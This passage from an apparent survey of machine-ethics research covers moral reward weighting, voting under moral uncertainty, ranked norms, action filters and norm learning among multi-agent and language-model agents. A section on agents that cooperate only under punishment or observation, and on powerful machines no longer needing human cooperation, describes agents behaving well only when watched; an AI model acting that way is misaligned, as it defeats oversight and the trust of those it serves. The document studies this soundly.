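The bin policy earns 0.84 less task return than the policy above it and 1.2 more moral return, so its combined return is higher when the moral weight w exceeds 0.84 ÷ 1.2 = 0.7. With w set at 0.71, the returns of an agent trained by Q-learning settled at those of the bin policy within 1,500 episodes.

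They also proved that a large enough weight exists under certain conditions. Each unethical policy falls short in moral return and may gain in task return, but a finite weight is enough to cancel that gain. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so any weight above the largest one required is enough for all of them.

The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that someone has already written the moral reward, and that at least one ethical policy exists. The last condition can fail when duties conflict. If the only way to rescue one person is to push another into a river, no policy maximises both parts of the moral reward, so the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so an agent that stops learning before finding it may still behave unethically. If the moral reward is wrong, giving it more weight makes the agent pursue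 the wrong thing more reliably.

### When the environment changes

The weight that guarantees ethical conduct in one environment may be too small in another. If path B becomes slower and its task reward falls from 6 to 4, w must exceed 3. With w still at 2.5, B's total reward falls from 11 to 9 while the unethical path's stays at 10, so the agent now chooses the unethical path even though the moral reward has not changed.

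*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers packages across a river. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the robot reaches them, and the robot can knock people off the narrow bridges. It gains moral reward for rescuing people and loses it for pushing them in. In one layout, the algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when the robot always started from the same square. The weight rose to 3.56 when it had to work from every possible state, because a robot one step from completing its delivery needs a strong incentive to turn back for someone drowning.

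In another layout, people fell in at a dangerous spot on the shore, and the algorithm returned a weight of 1.95. The trained robot made a rescue in all 877 test episodes in which someone fell in. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot to one of the bridges, the same robot made a rescue in only 61 of 791 such episodes. The algorithm returned a weight of 2.2 for the new layout, and a robot trained there at that weight made a rescue in all 817 such episodes.

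This confirms that the required weight changes with the layout, but it does not show that the old weight caused the 730 failures. The robot had also learned where people used to fall in. A different robot with no ethical weight also failed after the same change, making 99 rescues in 396 episodes, because it kept heading for the old spot. Testing the effect of the weight alone would require training a robot in the new layout with a weight of 1.95.

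Choosing an enormous weight for the moral reward from the start works in theory in a finite environment, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. A huge weight also magnifies small errors in the moral reward. If a faulty sensor subtracts 0.01 moral points for a harmless step, a weight of one million turns this into a penalty of 10,000, and the robot may never deliver anything.

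Recomputing the weight for each new environment is safer but soon takes a lot of computation. Dargasz ran the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people walking about, and it had not finished after two hours. Most real environments are much larger and change constantly.

Even a correct weight enforces a strict priority that people may not want. In one layout, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have delivered its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but it went straight to the person. When the robot started beside the delivery point, it walked around that point, probably because delivering the package would have ended the episode before the robot could earn the reward for the rescue.

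### Letting moral theories vote

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right also faces the problem that different theories' rewards may not share a scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. The simplest approach multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds the results. But the units are arbitrary. Counting millionths of a death instead of deaths makes the utilitarian reward a million times larger, so it outweighs every other theory's reward even though utilitarianism is no more likely to be true. It is unclear what common unit could measure both a death and a broken duty.

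Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each theory and gets the same budget of votes for each episode. At every step, it can cast votes from this budget for or against each action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence of its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to use its budget in the way that best serves its theory.

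They tested this on grid versions of the trolley problem. With a single decision per episode, holding votes back had no benefit, so each program cast all its votes for the action it ranked highest. The theory with the higher credence therefore always won, regardless of how many extra people diverting the trolley would save. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the programs had no advance information about how serious the second would be, they held back votes if the first was minor, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

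Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian program ranked pushing first, and the deontological program ranked doing nothing first. Switching was second best for both, but the agent almost never chose it, because the program with more credence could always impose its first choice. Training was also often unstable, because each program kept adapting to the others.

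Their alternative, *variance voting*, prevents the programs from voting tactically. For each theory, the agent estimates the return from each action, subtracts the average estimate and divides by a measure of how widely the estimates vary. It then weights each result by its credence in the theory and, for each action, adds the weighted results across theories. The table below applies this to the three-option problem, treated as a single decision with ten people in the larger group and equal credence in both theories.

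| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reward | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological reward | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Utilitarian vote after rescaling | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontological vote after rescaling | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Average vote | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching wins, as a reasonable compromise should. But variance voting has its own flaw, because adding an option that no theory favours can change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent in the ordinary trolley problem a "doomsday" button, worth −300 under the utilitarian program and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never pressed it, but it diverted the trolley less often than before. The button widens the range of utilitarian values so much that the difference between one death and ten becomes relatively small. If ten people are always on the track, diverting the trolley requires a credence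 in utilitarianism above 50% without the button and above about 77% with it.

Better engineering cannot remove every such fault. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that a voting system with no element of chance must make one voter a dictator if it ignores irrelevant options and respects unanimous preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the right method depends on the theories and the task. Someone also has to choose how much credence to give each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman can train an agent under many different credences, so that its designers can change them later without retraining it, but they leave open how an agent could revise them from experience.

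### Ranking moral values

Even within one moral theory, a single reward can hide the separate considerations behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts, so the person owes the friend an apology. A total reward shows only that the rescue scored higher. Separate rewards for the child's life and the promise would let designers see both considerations and how they compared.

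Keeping the rewards separate can also make more policies available. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning (2024)* argues that this may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. Suppose three policies have task and moral returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). At w = 1 their totals are 10, 8 and 10. A lower weight favours the first policy and a higher weight favours the third, so no weight selects the balanced one. A designer who wants the balanced policy has to combine the rewards in another way.

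One way to handle several values is to rank them. The agent first does as well as it can on the most important value, then uses the next one to choose among the policies that do equally well on it, and so on. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier guarantee to several values ranked in this way. In its example, an autonomous vehicle has the values of safety, achievement (the vehicle's own objective) and comfort, and it learned different behaviour depending on their order.

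Designers who rank values don't have to decide how many points of comfort equal one point of safety, but the ranking stays the same in every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the relative importance of moral considerations depends on context. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise, but keeping a promise to drive a friend to hospital matters more than helping a child find a toy. They also argue that achievement is not a moral value. If it ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes act less morally to complete its task.

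*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around ranked norms. It has 98 small grid environments based on the trolley problem, in which a robot must reach a goal and can pull levers or push people, animals and other robots. The robot gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 per step and loses 100 if it comes to harm. A separate moral cost records which norms it breaks and how badly.

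The benchmark scores a policy from 0 to 1 on each norm, then takes a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm is weighted so heavily that a 0.01 improvement on it counts for more than perfect scores on all the norms below. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. A third norm ranked above them would need a weight of 20,200, and a fourth more than two million.

In one scenario the robot can push one person to their death, switch the trolley so that it kills three, or do nothing and let it kill five. These are the scores under two possible rankings:

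| Action | Deaths | Score if "avoid personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |
| Switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

When avoiding personal harm ranks first, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. An agent can therefore score close to 1 while failing almost completely on the lower-ranked norms, so the scores for individual norms are more informative than the total.

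Rosen and colleagues compared four learning methods with a robot that acted at random. They report total scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking.

| Method | How it uses the moral cost | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Not at all | 0.05–0.96 |
| PPO, a standard learning method | Not at all | 0.02–0.52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty to keep the cost under a limit | 0.02–0.76 |
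| Constrained policy optimisation | Restricts each update to keep the cost under a limit | 0.47–0.91 |
| Shaped PPO | Subtracts a multiple of the cost from the task reward | 0.79–1.00 |

Shaped PPO, which uses a weighted sum much like the one with w, scored highest in all 14 cases. But its training reward included the same moral costs that the benchmark later used to score it. The result shows that a robot can learn ranked norms when someone has written them into its reward for that scenario, but not that it would follow them in a scenario where nobody had.

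The robot that acted at random outscored ordinary PPO in 12 of the 14 cases, so training on the task alone tended to make conduct worse than random behaviour. The random robot did best under a ranking that puts avoiding personal harm first, scoring 0.955 in a case where constrained policy optimisation scored 0.849. It has no moral competence, and probably scored well because a robot moving at random rarely pushes anyone under a trolley.

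Agents scored lower in more elaborate scenarios. Under a ranking that puts avoiding human deaths first, shaped PPO fell from 0.935 on the standard switch problem to 0.786 on a complex version called Switch7, and constrained policy optimisation fell from 0.890 to 0.470. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which two conflicting norms matter equally.

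### Filtering the agent's actions

A rule-based supervisor enforces moral rules separately from the reward. The agent learns its task as usual, while a separate program checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any that break the rules. No ethical weight is needed, because the agent cannot take a blocked action however much task reward it would earn.

This brings back the old difficulties with hand-written rules. A filter also suits prohibitions better than duties to act. It can stop a robot from stepping onto an occupied bridge, but to make the robot rescue someone in the water, it would have to block every action that doesn't lead to that person, so it would already have to encode how to perform the rescue.

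Filters can also leave an agent stuck. Dargasz trained a robot to deliver packages in a layout with two bridges, where a person stood permanently on the bridge along the shortest route. The robot learned to take that route, pushing the person off. When Dargasz switched on a filter against pushing people, the robot kept trying to enter the same bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 attempts. A robot trained with the filter on from the start learned to use the other bridge and completed all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone. Dargasz notes that Neufeld and colleagues met the same problem with an agent under a "normative supervisor". Designers therefore cannot assume that an agent will remain useful if they add a filter after training.

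The filter in this experiment was a neural network that had learned to estimate the risk of pushing someone. When Dargasz moved the person to the other bridge, the network did not detect the danger, and the robot pushed the person off 438 times in 1,000 episodes. A hand-written rule against stepping onto an occupied bridge square would have applied to both bridges.

### Learning which reasons outweigh others

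Dargasz proposes an agent that learns an explicit set of reasons. Each reason is a rule that links a fact to a duty, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" or "if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off". The agent also learns which duty has priority when it cannot fulfil both. A "moral judge" watches the agent and, when it goes wrong, tells it which reason it should have acted on. The agent then adds the missing rule or changes the order of priority. *MedEthEx*, an earlier medical system that Abel and colleagues describe, similarly learned from example cases which duties should override others, but it only recommended decisions.

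Once the agent has worked out its duty, separate neural networks carry it out. One performs rescues, another filters out actions that might push someone off a bridge, and a third makes deliveries. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to the bridge, only the rescue network needed retraining. On the large map where the search for an ethical weight ran out of time, the agent rescued people in 568 of the 577 episodes in which someone fell in. People can also inspect the agent's rules to see why it acted as it did.

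In a direct comparison, however, the robot with an ethical weight behaved better than the reason-based robot. Both trained in a layout where rescuing one person could mean pushing another off the bridge. The reason-based robot had learned that rescue comes first, and it pushed someone off in 44 of 1,000 episodes. The weighted robot never pushed anyone off. It had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned to wait beside the place where people fell in, whereas the reason-based robot recognised a reason to act only once someone was in the water.

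The fixed order of duties also took no account of how likely each harm was. Dargasz placed the reason-based robot in the same dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge and a 10% chance at each step that the other person would drown. The robot pushed someone off 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When the risk of drowning rose to 30% per step, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed someone off 450 times. Dargasz argues that the fixed order is defensible because the judge did not know these probabilities, but acknowledges that such information could be morally relevant in the real world. An agent that took it into account would again have to weigh one harm against another.

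An agent that learns the right reasons still needs a good reward, because the networks that carry out its duties learn from one. In these experiments the judge was a program that Dargasz wrote, and it required the robot to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it. The robot accepted the duty not to push people but stepped onto occupied bridges anyway, because its reward penalised only an actual push. The judge also required it to save the person who had fallen in first, but the robot saved whoever was nearest, because it was rewarded for getting everyone out of the water as quickly as possible.

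## Learning cooperation and norms from other agents

Moral rewards, rankings and filters come from a designer, but other agents can also change how an agent behaves. They can retaliate when it defects, punish it when it takes too much, or warn others about it. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward may then share, do its part of the work and follow rules.

### Why selfish learners usually defect

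Tit for tat can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish agent, but a learning agent first has to discover this, and early in training defecting earns more. Its partner still moves mostly at random and doesn't retaliate. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a random partner earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 2.5, so each agent learns to defect. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. To escape mutual defection, both agents would have to switch at about the same time and keep cooperating long enough to learn that it earns them more.

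### Dilemmas in space and time

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing a single action labelled "cooperate", but in most real dilemmas it has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games in which cooperation and defection are whole policies carried out through many small movements.

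Leibo and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A hit earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. The researchers trained selfish Q-learners for 40 million steps while varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful because they gained little by removing a rival, so their peaceful behaviour did not require concern for each other.

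In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. They cooperated more when the bonus for joint captures was larger. Some pairs learned to meet first and hunt together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a larger network made the harder behaviour in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, that was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack it was hunting together rather than alone. A payoff table would not show this difference, since both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma.

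In both of these games, agents with a higher discount factor, meaning they gave future rewards more weight, defected more. This was unexpected because in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares more about the future has more reason to cooperate with a partner who retaliates. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it collects the extra apples.

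### Aversion to unequal outcomes

Many people dislike unequal outcomes, which helps groups solve social dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) built this dislike into the rewards of agents that played in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and once agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there again. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

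An agent averse to inequality receives

u = r − (α/4) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead) − (β/4) × (sum of the amounts by which it is ahead)

where r is its own reward. The α term is a crude model of envy. The β term is a crude model of guilt, and has the same form as the penalty that Mao and colleagues gave their fruit-picking agents. Both terms compare fading totals of past reward, as that penalty did. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one agent has a recent total of 10 and the other four have 2 each, guilt costs the leader 0.4 points at that step, while envy costs each of the others 10.

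Guilt worked in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleared waste and the whole group collected far more apples. Envy did not help there, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the group's picking sustainable by fining agents that picked too much. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, so the group lost much of its reward.

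An envious agent can therefore protect a shared resource without being kind. In a separate two-player game, Hughes and colleagues let one agent press a button that removed its richer neighbour's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples.

More recent work combines several ethical principles, such as *maximin*, the principle of improving the position of whoever is worst off. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, trained agents that each collect berries of one colour and can throw berries to one another. Some colours are more plentiful than others. After each action, the agent receives a signal for each principle, based on whether the group's situation improved or got worse by that principle's standard. An agent that combines the principles adds the average of these signals to its task reward.

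| Society | Inequality (lower is better) | Berries held by the worst-off agent | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

The combined agents came first or second on every measure in the table. The utilitarian agents did not achieve the highest total, even though that was their objective, so rewarding a principle doesn't ensure that agents learn the best way to follow it. These are preliminary averages from one small game, and all the agents in each society followed the same principles.

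### Norms learned from punishment

Agents averse to inequality have to see one another's rewards, which competing companies would be unlikely to publish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a public record of punishments, which includes what each agent looked like when others decided whether to punish it. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict what the group would punish. The agent then earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that matches the prediction, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

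They tested these agents in a game with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents have different preferences. Half get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

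Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour than ordinary learners, and earned more even after subtracting the penalties they received. The total amount of punishment stayed about the same, but its target changed, so agents now stood to lose more by free-riding or planting the wrong colour.

The classifier's only standard of right and wrong is what the group has punished. Like a child whose community condemns only some thefts, the agents learn what others condemn, whether or not it is harmful. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early in training, they could settle on blue even though it is no agent's favourite.

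### A useless rule that helps agents learn

Punishment can also teach agents about harms they fail to discover on their own. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, placed eight agents at a time in a field with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. The delay was so long that agents left to themselves never learned which berry to avoid.

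In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that then hit the eater with a beam gained 15 points overall, while the eater lost 35. An agent that hit another that had broken no taboo lost 20 points. Selfish agents first learned to stop attacking at random, then to punish accurately, and then to avoid the taboo berry.

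A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents broke more rules early on, which gave them more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer taboo berries than agents with one taboo and were better at avoiding the poison. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, which no group with two taboos did. The extra rule raised total reward only in the middle of training, because unnecessary punishment also reduces reward. The later journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports that the additional taboo improved overall returns.

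The environment supplied the two taboos and rewarded the agents that enforced them, so the experiment explains how agents learn to follow rules but not where rules come from. The agents also did not need to know why a rule existed. An agent that had not worked out the effect of the poison could not tell the useful taboo from the useless one.

### Moral learners paired with one another

In most of these studies, every agent in a group had the same kind of reward. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) instead paired six different learners in every combination. One was selfish, and the utilitarian and deontological learners used the rewards described earlier. A "kindness" learner earned 5 points whenever it cooperated, an "equality" learner earned more the closer the two payoffs were, and a mixed learner combined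 those two rewards. Each pair played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish learner always defected. By the end of every run, it was exploiting the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed learners, which cooperated even when it defected. When those four played one another, they cooperated in every run.

The deontological learner kept cooperating with partners that exploited it, even though its duty allows it to defect against a defector. Tennant and colleagues gave each moral learner only its moral reward, not its game payoff, so after its partner defects, the deontological learner receives 0 whatever it does. Its steady cooperation probably came from how the program chose between actions with equal reward.

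Only the equality learner defended itself. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The equality learner defected against defectors because this made the payoffs equal. Mutual cooperation also gives equal payoffs, so it had nothing to gain by moving there from mutual defection, and two equality learners ended in mutual defection in half the runs. The equality learner also exploited the other moral learners in 15–20% of runs, although this lowered its reward. Longer training slowly removed this exploitation, so it was a sign of incomplete learning.

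The selfish learner behaved better when the payoffs gave it less reason to defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and in the Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates.

| Game | Selfish learner and a cooperative moral learner both cooperate | Selfish learner exploits its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% of runs | 100% |
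| Volunteer's Dilemma | Over 40% | 56–57% |
| Stag Hunt | Over 55% | Up to 43% |

An observer who saw only successful Stag Hunt runs could not tell the selfish learner from the kind one.

Designers can protect a cooperative agent by making its cooperation conditional. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built agents that begin sequential dilemmas by cooperating, resist exploitation, and then try to return to mutual cooperation.

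### Gossip and reputation

An agent can retaliate only against a partner it meets again. In a large population, reputation can take the place of repeated meetings, because an agent that mistreats one partner may lose the help of others. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) had reinforcement learners form private opinions of one another and pass them to their neighbours. In Harvest, this led the agents to earn higher rewards, behave more peacefully and pick more sustainably.

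Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied gossip among language-model agents. They told each agent to maximise its own long-term reward and did not train the models. In each round of their main game, a donor decides whether to give up some reward so that another agent gains a larger amount. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no two agents meet twice. The recipient can tell everyone what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to criticism.

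If donors refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, a donor that pays c now can expect to receive b in the next round. Helping is then worthwhile when γb is at least c. For example, if help costs 1 point and is worth 3, the discount factor must be at least one third. But if everyone ignores the gossip, refusing to help remains the best choice, so the theory alone could not predict what the models would do. Zhu and colleagues ran the game with no fixed end and found these rates of cooperation:

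| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The effect is large, although each figure averages only five runs. It persisted even though agents sometimes dishonestly praised defectors or criticised cooperators. When the researchers added an agent that always defected, the others criticised it and mostly stopped helping it. Cooperation fell sharply for most models when agents could send only a 1 or a 0, with no agreed meaning, instead of words.

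In their written reflections, the cooperative agents stressed reputation and long-term payoffs. Gossip led them to help by making it in their interest, without changing their goals.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Tennant and colleagues trained their agents from scratch with each partner, so their results do not show how an agent used to kind partners would cope with a selfish one. Agents that train together may rely on one another's habits and do badly with partners they did not train with.

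*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of about 85 scenarios to test for this. Researchers train a population of agents in a game, then place some of them (the focal population) in the same game with unfamiliar agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the physical setting stays familiar so the test isolates how well agents adapt to new social situations. In Cleanup, for example, a tester could replace three of five guilty agents with agents that never clear waste. Hughes and colleagues found guilty agents easy to exploit in mixed groups, so the remaining two would probably keep clearing waste while the newcomers ate the apples.

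These tests score the focal agents by their average reward, so they measure social skill rather than ethics. A selfish agent that exploits kind strangers would score well. To assess its conduct, a tester would also have to measure what happened to the strangers.

Studies that use Melting Pot do not always include the unfamiliar partners. *RPM* (2022) trained agents in six of the games and tested them in one new scenario per game. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out the test scenarios and gave every agent the group's total reward, which removes the conflict between individual and group. *SocialJax* (2025) is a newer evaluation suite for sequential social dilemmas.

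### When nobody can punish

A selfish agent cooperates to gain rewards and avoid punishments from others, so it has no reason to continue once these stop. Six of the eight models Zhu and colleagues tested never helped anyone when there was no gossip. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts. The models also tended to cooperate less when future rewards counted for less.

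An agent may also behave well only when others can see it. In Köster and colleagues' berry field, an agent gained 4 points for eating a taboo berry and lost 35 when punished. If no other berry was within reach, a selfish agent that knew the berry was harmless would gain by eating it whenever its chance of punishment was below 4/35, or about 11%. Hiding was difficult because an offender changed colour and stayed that way until someone punished it, but real misconduct often leaves no visible mark.

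Power can also remove an agent's incentive to cooperate or follow norms. In the donation game, an agent that needs no help gets no benefit from receiving it (b = 0), so a good reputation is worthless to it. An agent that the beam could not harm would have nothing to fear from breaking a taboo. Railton's argument has the same problem with machines that no longer need human cooperation.

### Whether habits outlast the incentive

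A learned habit can outlast the incentive behind it. Suppose other agents have always fined a simple Q-learner 35 points for eating a taboo berry worth 4. Leaving later rewards aside, it values the berry at −31. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Tennant and colleagues used, each taboo berry it eats after the fines stop moves this value 1% of the remaining distance towards 4. It would have to eat 216 of them before the value rose above zero. If it ate only one in every hundred it passed, this would take about 21,600 opportunities. If its training had ended, the habit might never change. But an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions could start eating the berry as soon as it realised that the fines had stopped.

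Leibo and colleagues likewise present their Q-learners as a model of cooperation "by habit" rather than by conscious deliberation. Habit would therefore be a weaker safeguard in agents that plan, unless they also value the norm itself.

Vinitsky and colleagues provide some evidence that norms can last. They stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps, and the classifiers still predicted the group's punishments well. Groups that had settled on one colour mostly kept planting it. But when the classifiers went on learning, the group's reward in another game rose early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that successful punishment removes the examples that taught the agents what to punish, so they forget and the old behaviour returns. The norm lasted because the researchers had fixed part of each agent, and agents could still punish one another throughout. To test directly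 whether the norm lasts without punishment, researchers could disable the punishing beam after training and count how often agents break the norm.

Concern for others that is built into an agent's reward does not depend on punishment. Hughes and colleagues tested this by putting two agents in separate rooms. One had all the apples and could press a button to send the remaining ones to the other, who could do nothing in return. Selfish agents did not press it, but agents with guilt built into their reward often did, even though they lost out by doing so. This shows that an agent can share when no other agent can reward or punish it, but its concern came from the designers rather than from a habit learned through punishment.

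Some language models also cooperate without an incentive. GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time without gossip, and Zhu and colleagues found that some chat models still cooperated often in games with a known end. Training may have given these models a general habit of helping, but the experiment did not test the cause. Cooperation also varies between games. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), all the models cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma than in a game where they contributed to a shared fund, possibly in part because the fund allowed partial contributions.

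People can follow a norm for its own sake, out of fear of punishment, or both. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (2022) suggests telling these motives apart by how much compliance changes with outside rewards. *Punish and Voice* (2013) modelled people's contributions to a shared fund as depending on self-interest and on how prominent the norm was. A norm that people have internalised could survive for a time without punishment.

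Norms may also last for the simpler reason that people like familiar behaviour and dislike the unexpected. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that much human enforcement comes from these preferences. Such enforcement could continue after a rule had lost its purpose, and it would protect a bad norm as readily as a good one.

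## Learning from human judgement, written principles and reasons

Designers can have agents learn moral norms from people instead of from one another, usually in one of four ways.

| Method | What people provide | What training does with it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Examples of people doing a task | Looks for a reward that would explain their choices | A reward for the agent to maximise |
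| Ethics shaping | Records of ordinary conduct, whatever its purpose | Adds a bonus or penalty where the agent departs sharply from what people do | An agent that does its own task more as people would |
| Moral classifier | Labels on descriptions of acts | Learns to predict the label of a new act | A score that steers the agent's choices |
| Human ratings | Choices between a language model's answers | Learns to predict which answer people prefer | A model whose answers earn high predicted ratings |

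### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it a good choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 point, and a person takes 14 steps around a sleeping cat when the direct route over it takes 10. That person's penalty for disturbing the cat must be at least 4 points. If the same person steps over the cat when the detour would take 20 steps, the penalty is at most 10. An agent that infers such a penalty can apply it in a room with a different layout, where copying the person's path would be useless.

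Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who cares about the cat and someone who fears it might both take the detour, but they would act differently if the cat needed help. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) lists further problems. Demonstrations of a particular task are expensive, so they often come from a few people, who may do the task badly and whose biases the agent may inherit. The agent may also fail to learn norms that depend on earlier events, such as returning what it has borrowed.

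*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It trains a small classifier to tell experts' answers from the model's, using only a few features of each answer. The classifier then supplies a reward for answering more like the experts. Using this reward improved models whether or not they had already been trained directly on the experts' answers. People can interpret the reward because it uses so few features, but it misses any ethical quality those features don't capture.

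### Ordinary conduct as a guide

Wu and Lin proposed ethics shaping as a method that takes fewer resources. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. An agent should therefore be able to learn what to avoid from records of people shopping, jogging or wandering about, even if none of them were doing the agent's task.

The method turns these records into a human policy, P_H, which gives the probability that a person would take each action in a given situation. While the agent learns its task, the method compares this with the agent's own policy, P_A, and changes the reward:

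- If the agent takes an action more often than people do, and people almost never take it, the agent loses c₁ × D.
- If the agent takes an action less often than people do, and people very often take it, the agent gains c₂ × D for taking it.
- Otherwise the reward stays the same.

The designer chooses c₁ and c₂. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies are:

D = Σ P_A(a) × ln(P_A(a) / P_H(a))

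Suppose people walk around a baby on the floor 95% of the time and step on its square 5%, while the agent steps there 90% of the time. D is 2.38. If the agent steps there only 10% of the time, D falls to 0.02, so the penalty almost disappears.

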